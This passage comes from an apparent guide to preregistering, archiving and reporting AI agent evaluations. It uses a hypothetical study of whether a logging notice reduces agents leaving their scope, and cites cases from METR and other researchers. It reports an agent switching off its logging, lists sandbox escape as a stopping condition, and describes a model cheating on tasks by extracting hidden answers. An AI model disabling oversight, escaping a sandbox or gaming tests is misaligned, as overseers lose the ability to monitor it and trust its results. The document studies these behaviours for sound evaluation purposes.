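| Outage of up to seven days | No | Nothing | Yes, collection continues | Resume |
| Longer outage | No | Possibly the model | Yes, collection ends | Close |
| Model withdrawn | No | The model | Yes, collection ends | Close, and register any study of the successor separately |
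| Scorer bug found on invented outputs | No | The scorer | No | Amend, rescore and resume |
| Scorer bug found from the results in each arm | Yes | The scorer | No | Rescore, then restart |
| Wrong prompt in one arm | Usually not | The experiment | No | Amend and restart |
| Escape from the sandbox | One | The sandbox, once repaired | Yes, collection ends | Close, then treat as a pilot for a safer design |
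| Exciting or disappointing results | Yes | Nothing | No | Restart, and report the stopped batch |

The spending limit is the hardest rule in the table to defend. The batch could reach $1,800 after 120 runs only if each run cost $15 instead of the expected $2. If nobody has seen outcomes and her manager offers more money, resuming would not favour either result, and the study would reach its planned power. But she promised not to raise the limit, and readers can't check that nobody looked at the outcomes before asking for the money. An evaluator who might get more money should say so in the protocol, set a maximum amount, and require that nobody scores any runs first. Without that clause, she closes the batch and can register a new study with a realistic budget.

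A hypothesis still belongs in the report after its study is closed. *When the harness decides success* reports that work on one hypothesis stopped partway through, and lists it as "not testable" for the tasks used. Readers can then see that the test was planned but produced no answer.

A stopped batch can be a good pilot. Sixty runs without the notice would estimate the baseline to within about 12 points either way, much more precisely than her original 20 did. They would also show what a run actually costs. She still shouldn't use the observed gap to choose the next sample size. Relabelling a failed test as a pilot is legitimate only if she says it began as a test. Otherwise, a disappointing result could end up reported only as a pilot in the methods section of the next study.

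### Pooling old and new runs

Resuming a stopped batch only makes sense if the old and new runs belong to the same experiment. When the hosting account for *What Does a Harness Repair?* ran out of money, the hosting company shut down the machine, and the researchers continued on another graphics processor of the same type. Following a registered rule, they reran 900 earlier calls for each of three models on the new processor, and every output was identical token for token. They therefore combined results from the two machines, except for one interrupted evaluation, which they discarded and reran from the start. The check was worthwhile because about 58% of one model's outputs had differed between two types of processor, although the study's conclusions were the same on both.

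An evaluator usually can't run this check on a hosted model, because the same prompt may give a different output each time and an unchanged version identifier doesn't rule out an update. Her blocks partly protect the comparison. Suppose an unannounced update lowers the share of runs that leave scope from 30% to 20%, and the notice has no effect. If each arm had 60 runs before the update, the update changes both arms equally and creates no gap. If she had instead finished 100 runs without the notice and only 20 with it before the update, then topped both arms up to 294 afterward, the pooled shares would be 23.4% and 20.7%, a 2.7-point gap due entirely to the update.

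Chen faced this problem in an experiment that translated parts of an agent's instructions into Chinese. Translating only the tool descriptions reduced collapses by 1.11 points more than translating everything, with an interval from 0.36 to 1.86. But the two arms had run at least a day apart on a service with no fixed model versions, and the design had only 17% power for a gap that small, so Chen did not claim that one translation was better. Pairing the same tasks across arms would not have fixed this, because a change in the model between the two runs would affect every pair.

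If someone has seen the results in each arm, pooling also requires a correction for that look. Testing at the 5% level after 60 runs per arm and again after 294 would give a false positive about 9% of the time. If the evaluator planned the look, she applies the stricter thresholds of a group-sequential design. For an unplanned look, there may be no valid correction. If she would have announced an effect at p < 0.05 after 60 runs, that first test alone has a 5% false positive rate, and a second test at any threshold would raise the total above 5%.

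The registered minimum stops her from making any confirmatory claim from 60 runs. If her only choices after the look were to finish the planned 294 or give up, an ordinary test of all 294 would still have a false-positive rate of no more than 5%. But readers can't know that those were her only choices. She might have kept the old runs because they looked promising, and would have replaced them with fresh ones if they hadn't. If the notice has no effect, choosing that way raises the chance of wrongly finding that it helps from 2.5% to about 3.4%. So once she has looked at the arms, she should leave the old runs out of the test and collect 294 fresh ones per arm. At $2 a run, replacing the 120 old runs costs $240.

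## Archiving an aborted or underpowered batch

Suppose the provider's service does not come back within the seven days the stopping rule allows. The evaluator closes the batch with 120 usable runs, 60 in each arm, out of the 588 she planned. She should archive these runs rather than delete them and start a new study, even though she can't draw a confirmatory conclusion from them. Archiving means storing everything from the batch so that nobody edits it afterwards, with a short public record of what happened.

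### What a deleted batch hides

Suppose the notice has no effect, and an evaluator runs the full study five times. The first four batches show an average gap of zero, and she deletes them. In the fifth, the share of runs that leave scope is 8 percentage points lower with the notice, and the p-value is 0.025. She publishes that batch. Its protocol has a valid hash and timestamp, and every run in the batch is genuine.

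Readers who had all five batches could combine them and would find a drop of 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from a 4.7-point drop to a 1.5-point rise. That interval excludes the 10-point drop that would justify adding the notice. Readers who had only the fifth batch would probably conclude that the notice works.

Deleting a batch that ended because of an outage causes no such bias. But once the files are gone, readers can't tell it from a batch that someone deleted because of its results. The evaluator should therefore publish a numbered record of every batch as well as every plan.

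### What to keep

For the logging study, the archive would contain:

- the frozen protocol, the proof of its timestamp and every amendment
- all 160 runs that started, including the 17 that the outage cut off and the 23 that finished too close to it to count
- the full log of each run, in a separate file from its score, so that others can rescore it
- the agent's version identifier, the scorer, the analysis script, the software versions and all random seeds
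- the time of the stop and the reason for it, with a copy of the provider's outage notice
- the name of anyone who had seen outcomes, and when they saw them
- a list of the hashes of all these files

Small items, such as a random seed, are easy to leave out of an archive. In the unreviewed preprint *Beyond Success Rate*, Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated robots use their stored memories. For one study, they calculated an interval by resampling the data but did not archive the random seed. When they recalculated the interval, its lower end moved from 8.3 to 10.0 points. The difference is harmless, but nobody can now reproduce the original interval exactly. They also made the hashes for that study only during a later audit, so the hashes cannot rule out earlier changes.

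Keeping an old task list can matter much more. In another study, Luo and colleagues removed 51 of 150 test sequences and added 44 others without recording the reason at the time. They later said the robot was physically unable to complete the 51. Because they still had the old list, they could estimate how much the change might affect the result. Memory raised the success rate by 62 points on the new list. Adding back the 51 sequences as failures both with and without memory would lower that gain to 46 points. Even under the impossible assumption that the robot succeeded on all 51 without memory and failed on all of them with it, the gain would be 20 points. Luo and colleagues still can't rule out selection bias, because they hadn't set the rule for removing sequences beforehand.

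### Closing and labelling the archive

When data collection ends, the evaluator gets a timestamp for the list of hashes and stops changing the files. If she later finds a bug in the scorer, she puts the new scores in a separate, dated folder. If she edited the archive directly, readers couldn't tell a correction from an attempt to reclassify inconvenient runs.

The researcher also keeps the archive apart from the data behind her main results. Analysis scripts often read every file in a folder, so an aborted batch stored in the wrong folder could end up in the next study's test.

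Each batch also needs a status label. Five are enough:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Completed | All the planned runs finished |
| Aborted | Data collection ended before the planned number of runs was complete |
| Not run | The evaluator registered the batch but launched no runs |
| Underpowered | The batch has too few usable runs for its planned power |
| Superseded | A later batch has replaced this one, and the record names it |

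The evaluator labels every batch completed, aborted or not run, and adds "underpowered" or "superseded" where they apply. A completed batch can be underpowered, for instance if all 600 runs finish but a faulty sandbox invalidates 100 of them, leaving 250 usable runs per arm. That batch would still exceed the registered minimum of 235, so the evaluator would carry out the registered test.

None of the labels depends on the result. A batch that ran as planned and found no effect is labeled "completed", and calling it "failed" would invite someone to leave it out.

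Separate labels prevent a problem found in Luo and colleagues' table of excluded studies. One row groups several pilots under the reason "underpowered, not run, or development-exposed", so a reader can't tell which of them produced any data. A much more informative row covers a study of 1,200 simulated episodes that was too small to resolve an effect of a few points. It lists the differences found (1.7 and 4.0 points) and the larger test that superseded the study.

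### The record for the logging study

The evaluator's public record could be this short:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Batch | Logging notice, batch 1 |
| Status | Aborted, underpowered |
| Plan | Registered protocol with Amendment 1 |
| Runs planned | 588 valid runs, 294 per arm |
| Runs completed | 120 usable, 60 per arm (160 started, 143 finished) |
| Reason for stopping | The provider's service failed on 14 May at 02:10 and was still down seven days later |
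| Closed | 21 May |
| Outcomes seen before closing | None, by anyone |
| Permitted uses | Estimating the baseline and the cost per run, finding faults in the sandbox or scorer, and describing the results with intervals |
| Uses ruled out | The registered test, and adding these runs to a later confirmatory batch |
| Superseded by | Nothing so far |

The researcher lists the batch's permitted uses before anyone scores the runs, so that she can't later add the runs to another study only if they help its result. Other researchers can still include the batch when they combine results from many studies, as long as they include it regardless of what it found.

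### What recent records let readers check

Luo and colleagues aborted the first run of a comparison between two memory designs because a clock error could make the software delete new memories before attaching the robot's actions to them. They preserved the partial runs but didn't use them or base any claims on them. They repaired the clock, tested the repair and started again. Their table entry explains the fault but leaves out how many episodes had finished, when the run stopped and whether anyone had seen the success rates. Readers therefore can't rule out that disappointing results prompted the search for a bug.

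Nicolaysen (2026) gives most of these details in *norregel*, an unreviewed preprint. It describes a benchmark of 916 questions about amounts, percentages and age limits in Norwegian law, and two preregistered studies that use it. A table lists 11 pilots and abandoned runs excluded from the first study's results, with each one's start time, number of answers, scores and reason for exclusion.

One of these was a run of a small Norwegian language model that Nicolaysen stopped after 109 answers. Nearly half of the answers Nicolaysen had read by then had reached the length limit. The replacement run used a different prompt format. Because Nicolaysen had read answers before the run was discarded, readers will want to know whether the replacement scored higher. Six of the 109 discarded answers were correct (5.5%), compared with 8.2% of all 916 in the replacement. A difference that small could easily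 be chance, so there is little sign that discarding the run improved the score. Comparing the two runs on the same 109 questions would be a better check.

For the second study, Nicolaysen reports that "no run was discarded or stopped". This is true of the eight models in the results, but the registered list had 11. Two of the missing models were no longer available to new users, and a free usage quota was too small for the third. The paper lists all three and gives the reasons, but a reader who relied only on the quoted sentence would miss them. An archive should therefore have an entry for every planned arm or model, including those that never started.

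Studies that found nothing or never began are the easiest to leave out. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026), an unreviewed preprint on how well one language model can convey a concept to another in words, includes them in an appendix of about 30 plans and checks. Most entries have a date and an outcome, such as "null", "not supported" or "not run". Readers can see how many things the researchers tried besides the ones they emphasize.

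The list is less useful for checking a particular entry. Spangher and colleagues mark one test as run but "not reported in this draft", with no result or explanation. For some plans they refer to a note file instead of printing a hash, and their data statement gives no address for the repository. They also shorten the hashes, a few of them to eight characters. An ordinary computer could find an altered plan whose hash starts with the same eight characters within hours, so an archive should give all 64 characters.

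*Certifying Compressed Language Models* is a good example of how to archive superseded results. The audit relies on a large collection of comparisons between compressed models and their originals. Faulty software had silently dropped some of these comparisons, and repairing it enlarged the usable collection by 44%. Both versions are public, along with the differences between them, so readers can confirm that the audit's main verdicts did not change. This matters because the repair came after the researchers had seen results, and a reader might suspect them of searching for better numbers. An early release with the withdrawn verdicts is still online. For the audit's own experiment, the researchers released the result on every test item, so others can recalculate the totals.

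### When the files cannot be public

Some archives contain files that the evaluator can't publish. She can restrict access to them and still publish the record, the hashes and any results that are safe to release.

Test items are often withheld because future models could train on them. Nicolaysen withholds the questions, the correct answers, and the run logs, which contain the answers. The public files include the scoring code and the class of each answer: correct, outdated, wrong or uninterpretable. Readers can recount the scores but can't check whether an answer key is right, which is a real limitation because earlier checks found five questions with wrong keys. Anyone who wants to test another model on the questions must arrange it with Nicolaysen's company, which sells such evaluations. Nicolaysen discloses this interest, but an independent custodian would be better placed to decide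 who gets access.

Restricting access to an archive also isn't proof that the items stayed secret. Nicolaysen built the benchmark with an AI coding assistant, and a setting on the account allowed the assistant's provider to train on its sessions. The setting was on when Nicolaysen first checked it, the day after saving the first question files, and it was off within three hours. Nobody outside the provider can tell whether a model was trained on any of the sessions. An evaluator who discovers a leak should add its date to the record. Results from models trained before that date remain usable.

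If the outputs are dangerous, such as working code for a cyberattack, the public record can include their number and scores but omit their text. At least one outside organization should hold the transcripts or be able to inspect them, because checking the scores requires reading the outputs.

The evaluator may have a legal duty to delete someone's personal data, which conflicts with keeping every file. She should store each person's data in a separate file so that she can delete one, recording the date and reason, without invalidating the hashes of the others. Others could guess something as short as a phone number from its hash, so she should add a long random number to each file before hashing it and delete that number along with the file.

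An evaluator usually can't archive a proprietary model, so she has to archive its outputs instead. Luo and colleagues used a closed model for planning in one of their studies and can't regenerate its sessions exactly, but others can replay the later steps from the archived decisions. A provider's contract may also forbid publishing outputs or even naming the model. Before the batch starts, the evaluator should get the provider's agreement that she may publish the batch's status, the number of runs and the reason it ended. Otherwise, the provider could keep a disappointing batch out of the record.

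Copyright can restrict an archive too. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* saved the full text of the 17 papers, web pages and documents it audited, but lacked permission to republish many of them. It released each source's address and version, hashes of the saved copies, and a script for downloading the originals. A reader can verify a source this way as long as it stays online unchanged. If a company has since edited its page, the hash won't match, and the reader will need access to the private copy to see the original wording.

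## Reporting an underpowered batch

Once the logging batch is closed and archived, the evaluator can run the scorer. The agent left its scope in 18 of the 60 runs without the notice (30%) and 13 of the 60 with it (21.7%). That is a fall of 8.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 24 points to a rise of about 7. People will be tempted to quote the 8.3-point fall alone, since it is close to the 10 points she planned to detect. She has to decide who needs to hear about this result and how to word it.

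### When she has to report it

Clinical researchers have the clearest rules for studies that stop early. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of certain drug and device trials to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last primary outcome data, even if the trial stopped early. Williams, Tse and colleagues explain in *Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database* (2015) that sponsors who miss the deadline can face fines or lose federal funding. The regulation that implements the law, *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (eCFR, 2016), also penalizes false or misleading entries. According to guidance from UCLA, since January 2017 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has required results from every clinical trial it supports, including behavioural trials that the law doesn't cover.

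These rules cover trials on people, so an evaluator of AI models has a similar duty only if her funder, contract or registry imposes one. Even without such a duty, she should report an underpowered batch in three situations.

If a researcher's team has set a date for deciding whether to release the agent, the team needs to know by then that the study was inconclusive. Otherwise, someone may take her silence to mean that she found no problem. If a transcript shows the agent doing something dangerous, she should tell the agent's developer as soon as she has checked the transcript, without waiting for a larger sample. If she uses the batch to plan another study, she has to say so in that study's protocol.

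### What 60 runs per arm can show

Under the formulas she used to set her sample size, a gap between two arms of 60 runs is significant only if it exceeds about 15.5 points. If the true shares are 30% and 20%, the observed gap has a standard error of 7.9 points. The threshold is 0.70 standard errors above the true gap of 10 points, so the batch has about 24% power to detect the planned effect.

A batch this small can reach significance only by overestimating a 10-point drop. The average size of a significant drop is

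> D + s × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))

where D is the true drop, s is the standard error and z is the distance from D to the threshold in standard errors. φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z, and 1 − Φ(z) is the area beyond it. For the logging batch, this gives 10 + 7.9 × 1.29, or about 20 points, twice the true drop. The same calculation for other true drops, including the rare significant results in the wrong direction, gives:

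| True drop from 30% | Power | Average size of a significant gap | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 9% | 20 points | 3.9 times |
| 10 points | 24% | 20 points | 2.0 times |
| 15 points | 50% | 21 points | 1.4 times |
| 20 points | 79% | 23 points | 1.1 times |

The average significant gap is nearly the same in every row, so readers could learn very little from its size about how well the notice works. If the true drop were 5 points, about 5% of significant results would show a rise instead.

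Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this overestimate the exaggeration ratio. They recommend calculating it after a study as well as before, using an assumed true effect based on evidence from outside the study's data. In their calculations, the ratio is only 1.12 at 80% power and becomes a problem below about 50%. One of their examples is a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). But other research suggests that such factors rarely shift the share of girls by more than about one point. If the true difference were one point, then even with 2,972 people, a significant result would be about eight times too large on average, and 19% of significant results would have the wrong sign.

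Lakens (2025) is sceptical of these calculations. He quotes Gelman saying their value is fundamentally rhetorical, and notes that Gelman would not use the method in practice, although the 2014 paper had recommended it quite firmly. The criticism partly applies here, because the evaluator's result is far from significant and an exaggeration ratio can't correct it. Her estimate also doesn't need correcting, as long as she would have published it whatever it was, because the exaggeration comes from selecting significant results. The calculation is useful mainly for explaining why she doesn't run the registered test on a batch this short.

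### The report paragraph

She wrote the verdict for a short batch into her protocol, along with a promise to give the 90% and 95% intervals. The paragraph in her report could read:

> We planned 588 valid runs of [version of the agent]. An outage ended the batch with 120 usable runs, 60 per arm, which is too few, so we draw no confirmatory conclusion. The agent left its scope in 18 of 60 runs without the notice and 13 of 60 with it, a difference of −8.3 percentage points (90% interval −21.4 to 4.8; 95% interval −23.9 to 7.3). These results are consistent with the 10-point drop we planned to detect, a much larger drop, no effect and a small rise. The agent completed 48 of 60 jobs without the notice and 44 of 60 with it, a difference of −6.7 points (95% interval −21.8 to 8.4). With 60 runs per arm, the registered test would have had about 24% power to detect a drop from 30% to 20%. Nobody had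 seen any outcomes when we closed the batch.

The counts let readers recalculate everything else. The verdict comes before the estimate, so anyone who copies the estimate will reach the verdict first. She reports no p-value because the archive record rules out the test.

A bad version of the same paragraph might be:

> Logging notices cut unsafe behaviour by 28%. The study was slightly underpowered but showed a promising trend (p = 0.30), with no difference in the number of jobs completed. Observed power was only 18%, which explains why the result did not reach significance.

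Above it is a chart with two bars, at 30% and 22%, on an axis that starts at 15%.

The first sentence states as fact an effect that the study could not establish, and expressing the 8.3 points relative to the baseline makes the effect sound bigger. "Slightly underpowered" understates the shortfall, since the batch had only about a fifth of its planned runs.

"Trend" suggests that the gap would have persisted if the batch had continued. But even if the notice had no effect, about one batch in seven would show a drop of at least 8.3 points. Researchers also tend to reserve the word for results they like. An evaluator who would not have called an 8-point rise a trend towards worse behaviour should not use the word for a fall.

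Reporting "no difference" is the opposite mistake, because the agent completed four fewer jobs with the notice and the interval includes a drop of 22 points. Her team would want to know about a drop that large. The bad paragraph presents a non-significant result as encouraging when it favours the notice and as no difference when it doesn't. It also ignores the evaluator's commitment not to call the notice safer if completed jobs fell by more than 5 points, even after a full study.

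The chart is likely to do the most damage, because people can share it without the text. Its shortened axis makes the bar for the notice less than half as tall as the other, although the share is only about a quarter lower. If she wants a chart, she should plot the difference with its interval, mark zero and the 10-point drop, and put "aborted batch, no conclusion" in the title.

### Power calculated from the result

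The writer of the bad paragraph got 18% by assuming that the true effect equaled the observed drop of 8.3 points, then calculating the power to detect it. Statisticians call this observed power, and some statistical programs report it automatically. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, show that it adds nothing to the p-value, because each determines the other. In a test like the evaluator's, a p-value of 0.05 always goes with an observed power of about 50%, and 0.30 with about 18%. Low observed power therefore can't explain why the result wasn't significant, because it only restates the p-value.

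Observed power can also make weaker evidence for no effect look stronger. Suppose one batch of this size had 18 out-of-scope runs without the notice and 10 with it, and another had 18 and 17. Neither result is significant, and observed power is about 41% for the first batch and 5% for the second. Someone who finds a null result more convincing when power is high would take the first batch as better evidence that the notice does nothing, even though the out-of-scope rate fell by 13 percentage points in that batch and by less than 2 in the second.

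The 24% in the evaluator's report avoids this problem because it is based on the shares in her protocol. It can still mislead if she uses it to interpret the result, because power describes what the design could detect rather than what the data showed. With 60 runs per arm, a 20-point drop would have reached significance about 79% of the time. The nonsignificant result still does not rule out a drop that large, because the 95% interval extends to a drop of 24 points. Hoenig and Heisey make the same point with an effect that a study had a 97% chance of detecting but that was still inside its 95% interval.

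Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) argues that power calculated after a study isn't automatically invalid, and that people often explain the warning against it badly. This is compatible with the evaluator's approach, because the timing of a power calculation doesn't matter if its effect size comes from the protocol.

### What one transcript can show

Suppose the evaluator finds that the agent switched off the logging in one run with the notice. She compares the command with the state of the sandbox, confirms that the task and prompt contained no instruction to do this, and has a colleague read the transcript. She can then report that this version of the agent switched off the logging in one of 60 runs with the notice. The small batch doesn't weaken that claim, because one verified case is enough to show that it happened.

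She can learn much less from this one run about how often the agent switches off the logging. The 95% Wilson interval for one run in 60 goes from 0.3% to 9%. She also can't conclude that the notice provoked the behaviour. If the agent had switched off the logging in none of the 60 runs without the notice, that would be weak evidence, because a single event unrelated to the notice would fall in the arm with the notice half the time.

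Failing to see a behaviour in 60 runs doesn't show that the agent never does it. If the true rate is p, the chance of 60 runs without it is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

> (1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer, 5%. This is a one-sided bound. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about 6%, because it allows a 2.5% chance of error on that side instead of 5%. An agent that switches off the logging in 1% of runs has about a 55% chance of completing 60 runs without doing so. At the same rate, it would switch off the logging in about 1,000 of 100,000 jobs after release.

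Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 runs with no cases, and to 0.1% about 3,000. These figures assume that the runs are independent and that the scorer never misses the behaviour. If the scorer misses one case in five, the bound after 60 runs rises from 4.9% to about 6.1%. The evaluator should therefore write "we saw this in none of 60 runs, which is consistent with a rate of up to about 5%" rather than "the agent does not switch off logging".

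### A trial with enough people but too few successes

A batch can finish as planned and still be underpowered. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, reports a randomized trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience used harmless materials to attempt tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus. One arm had only the internet, and the other also had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The primary outcome was completing three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

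The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the model arm to succeed, and calculated that they needed about 75 people per arm for 90% power. They recruited enough people, but the tasks were much harder than expected. Only 5 of 76 people in the internet arm (6.6%) and 4 of 77 in the model arm (5.2%) completed all three tasks. The ratio of the model arm's success rate to the internet arm's was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

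Hong and colleagues handle much of this well. They give the counts, say that the trial was underpowered, and compare their assumptions with what happened. The test they originally registered works poorly when successes are rare, so they replaced it with Fisher's exact test and registered the change before anyone knew which participants were in which arm. They also calculate power for fixed odds ratios, which avoids the observed-power fallacy. They report about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% for a tripling. These figures look somewhat high for Fisher's test. A direct calculation with a 6.6% baseline gives about 23% and 58%, so they may have used a different method.

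Their abstract is harder to defend. They conclude that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion" but "were associated with a modest performance benefit". Whether the first claim holds depends on whether the effect is measured as a difference or a ratio. An interval for the difference in completion rates, based on Wilson limits, runs from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7, so the trial rules out the 21.6-point rise it was designed to detect. But it doesn't rule out a doubling of the success rate, which could be substantial for someone worried about many novices attempting this work.

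The claim of a modest benefit is based mainly on analyses other than the primary one. After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a model to all five tasks and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, meaning no effect. They also found that people with the models generally got further through the tasks, with an 81% to 96% probability of a benefit depending on the task. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model arm succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet arm (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the p-value was 0.025, not corrected for testing several tasks.

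These results are a good reason to run another trial. The conclusion could have been:

> Too few people completed the core tasks to tell whether language models help. The results rule out a rise of 20 percentage points but are consistent with a doubling or a halving of the success rate. Exploratory analyses suggest that people with access to the models made more progress on individual tasks.

### Three time horizons for one model

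More runs would not have solved the problem that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had in June 2026. It was measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) published the result under three ways of treating these attempts:

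| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Each way of treating cheating attempts has a serious flaw. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for exploiting bugs. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The intervals account for chance but not for the choice of treatment, which is why the first one ends at 40 hours although another defensible treatment gives 71 hours.

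METR did not call any of the three figures a robust measurement. In a preregistered study, the standard method would supply the primary result, and the other two figures would be checks on it. Here the checks differ so much from it that publishing only the 11.3-hour figure would have misled readers, even though the rule that produced it was set first.

The individual cases of cheating are much firmer evidence than the time horizon. A transcript in which the model extracts the hidden answer shows that it can cheat this way and sometimes does. METR also reports that it detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The detected rate depends on how well the evaluators detect cheating, and they think the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

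Although the measurement failed, METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An evaluator can reasonably do this if she names the other evidence, as METR did, but readers should then judge the conclusion by that evidence. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

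OpenAI published its safety report on the model, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), on 9 July, 13 days after METR's post. A better measurement that arrived months later would not have helped anyone deciding about the release. At least some of the press also reported the caveat. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* presented the episode as a failed measurement, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) put the problem in its headline.

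### Developers who would not work without AI

Another METR result fared worse. In early 2025, METR's researchers found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, with an interval from 2% to 39%. That August, they began a larger experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers chose their own tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI.

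METR (2026) announced in February that it would redesign the experiment because the data gave an unreliable signal. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove more developers away. Developers who worked on something else while an AI agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

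The researchers published the estimates anyway. For the ten developers from the first study, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but bias is a bigger problem than sample size. If developers keep the tasks where AI helps most out of the experiment, recruiting ten times as many developers would narrow the interval but leave the estimate biased. METR thinks the estimated speedups are probably too low for this reason, and describes the data as only very weak evidence about the size of any speedup.

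Some options for a new experiment would address particular causes of the bias. Shorter and better-paid experiments might lose fewer developers, and assigning fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing their tasks. Having each developer work either entirely with AI or entirely without it would reduce the bias from task selection, but it would put off even more developers and lower the power.

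People soon quoted the 18% as a finding. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) responded to posts claiming that new research showed an "18% productivity boost". Those posts left out the interval, the ten developers behind the figure and the researchers' view that the data were unreliable. Their arithmetic was also wrong, since finishing a task in 18% less time would mean doing about 22% more work per hour. METR's original wording, "a speedup of -18%", may have added to the confusion, because a careful reader could take it for a slowdown.

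The difference between the two cases may be partly due to how easy the numbers were to quote. A single figure of 18% is easy to repeat by itself, whereas a reporter choosing among three time horizons, from 11 to more than 270 hours, would notice that something is wrong. Two cases can't establish this, but the evaluator's 8.3 points look much more like the 18%, since they are also a single figure that is easy to quote.

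### Whether to publish the estimate

The best argument for withholding the difference between the arms is that 8.3 points is so close to the planned effect that many readers would take it as confirmation, whatever the evaluator wrote around it. She could announce that the batch was aborted and give the number of runs but not the difference, so that nobody could turn it into a headline.

The argument for publishing is that small studies become useful when someone combines them. Suppose an outage ends each of five evaluators' batches after 60 runs per arm. Pooling their data would give an estimate of the notice's effect to within about 7 points, as precise as the full study would have given. This works only if all five publish, whatever they found.

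Evidence from clinical trials suggests that journals alone would not prevent such selection. Williams and colleagues examined 905 terminated trials with entries in the ClinicalTrials.gov results database. They found primary outcome data in the database for 72% of them, but in journals for only 22%. Among trials that had enrolled a fifth or less of their target, close to where the logging batch ended, the shares were 54% and 6%. All 905 trials had posted some results, so the shares for terminated trials in general may well be lower.

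Terminated trials were also much more likely to have primary outcomes published in a journal when researchers stopped them because of the trial's own data (46%) than for other reasons, most often slow recruitment (14%). Stopping because of the results biases the estimate, but running out of participants usually doesn't, so the terminated trials that are more likely to be published are the ones with more suspect estimates.

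The American rules for terminated trials offer a compromise that gives other researchers the numbers without letting the sponsor present them in the entry as a discovery. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Outcome Measures and Statistical Analyses* (2024), a sponsor whose enrolment fell well below target must still submit the outcome data but isn't expected to submit a statistical analysis. If the trial stopped before anyone collected outcomes, the sponsor enters zero for the number of participants analysed and still reports how many people took part and any harm they suffered. The library's guidance adds that the entry should explain why the outcomes are missing. A trial that never enrolled anyone gets the status "withdrawn" and needs no results. According to NIH's *What Study Information Should Be Included on a ClinicalTrials.gov Entry?* (2026), entries contain no narrative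 or interpretation of the findings.

This is the right model for the logging batch. The evaluator has archived the logs and the scorer. If those files are public, anyone can count 18 and 13, so withholding the estimate would only let someone else publish it first, perhaps without the interval. If she decided whether to report the estimate after seeing it, she would also be selecting results. She avoided that by listing "describing the results with intervals" among the permitted uses before she scored any runs.

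The case for pooling is weaker when the data are biased. Adding METR's productivity estimates to a meta-analysis would carry the selection problem into the combined result. Publishing them was still worthwhile, because the researchers also released the data and explained what had gone wrong. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a forum post, assumes effects for the missing tasks and developers to explore how much the selection could matter. It gets a 20% speedup from assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large one, and does not present that figure as a best guess. If METR had announced only that the experiment had failed, other researchers could not have checked such assumptions against the data.

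An evaluator who publishes the estimate can still make it less likely to be quoted without its caveats. METR (2025) describes trying to be as accurate as possible at every length, from one sentence to a full paper. For the logging batch, the counts and intervals belong in the archive record and the full report. The title, the abstract and any post about the study should leave out the 8.3-point estimate because they don't have room to explain it. The one-sentence version is "An outage ended our study too early to tell whether the logging notice works."

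## How to check a preregistered evaluation, and whether the practice works

When evaluators call a study preregistered, readers learn only that a plan exists. To find out whether the plan constrained the study, they have to compare it with the report. Suppose another team has run the logging study to completion. In their report, 88 of 296 runs without the notice left scope (29.7%), compared with 59 of 281 runs with it (21.0%, p = 0.016).

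### Comparing a report with its plan

A reader starts by finding the protocol. If the report doesn't link to it, she can search the registries for the researchers' names or write to the researchers. If they can't produce a protocol, she should read the results as exploratory. Once she has the protocol, she recomputes the hashes and checks the timestamp.

She then has to compare the registration date with the start of the evaluation's earliest logged run, including runs from aborted batches. In *Frontier Lag* (2026), a preprint on how academic papers represent what AI can do, the researchers write that they time-stamped their OSF registration before posting the manuscript. Researchers post a manuscript after analysing the data, so this order alone doesn't show that the plan came before the results.

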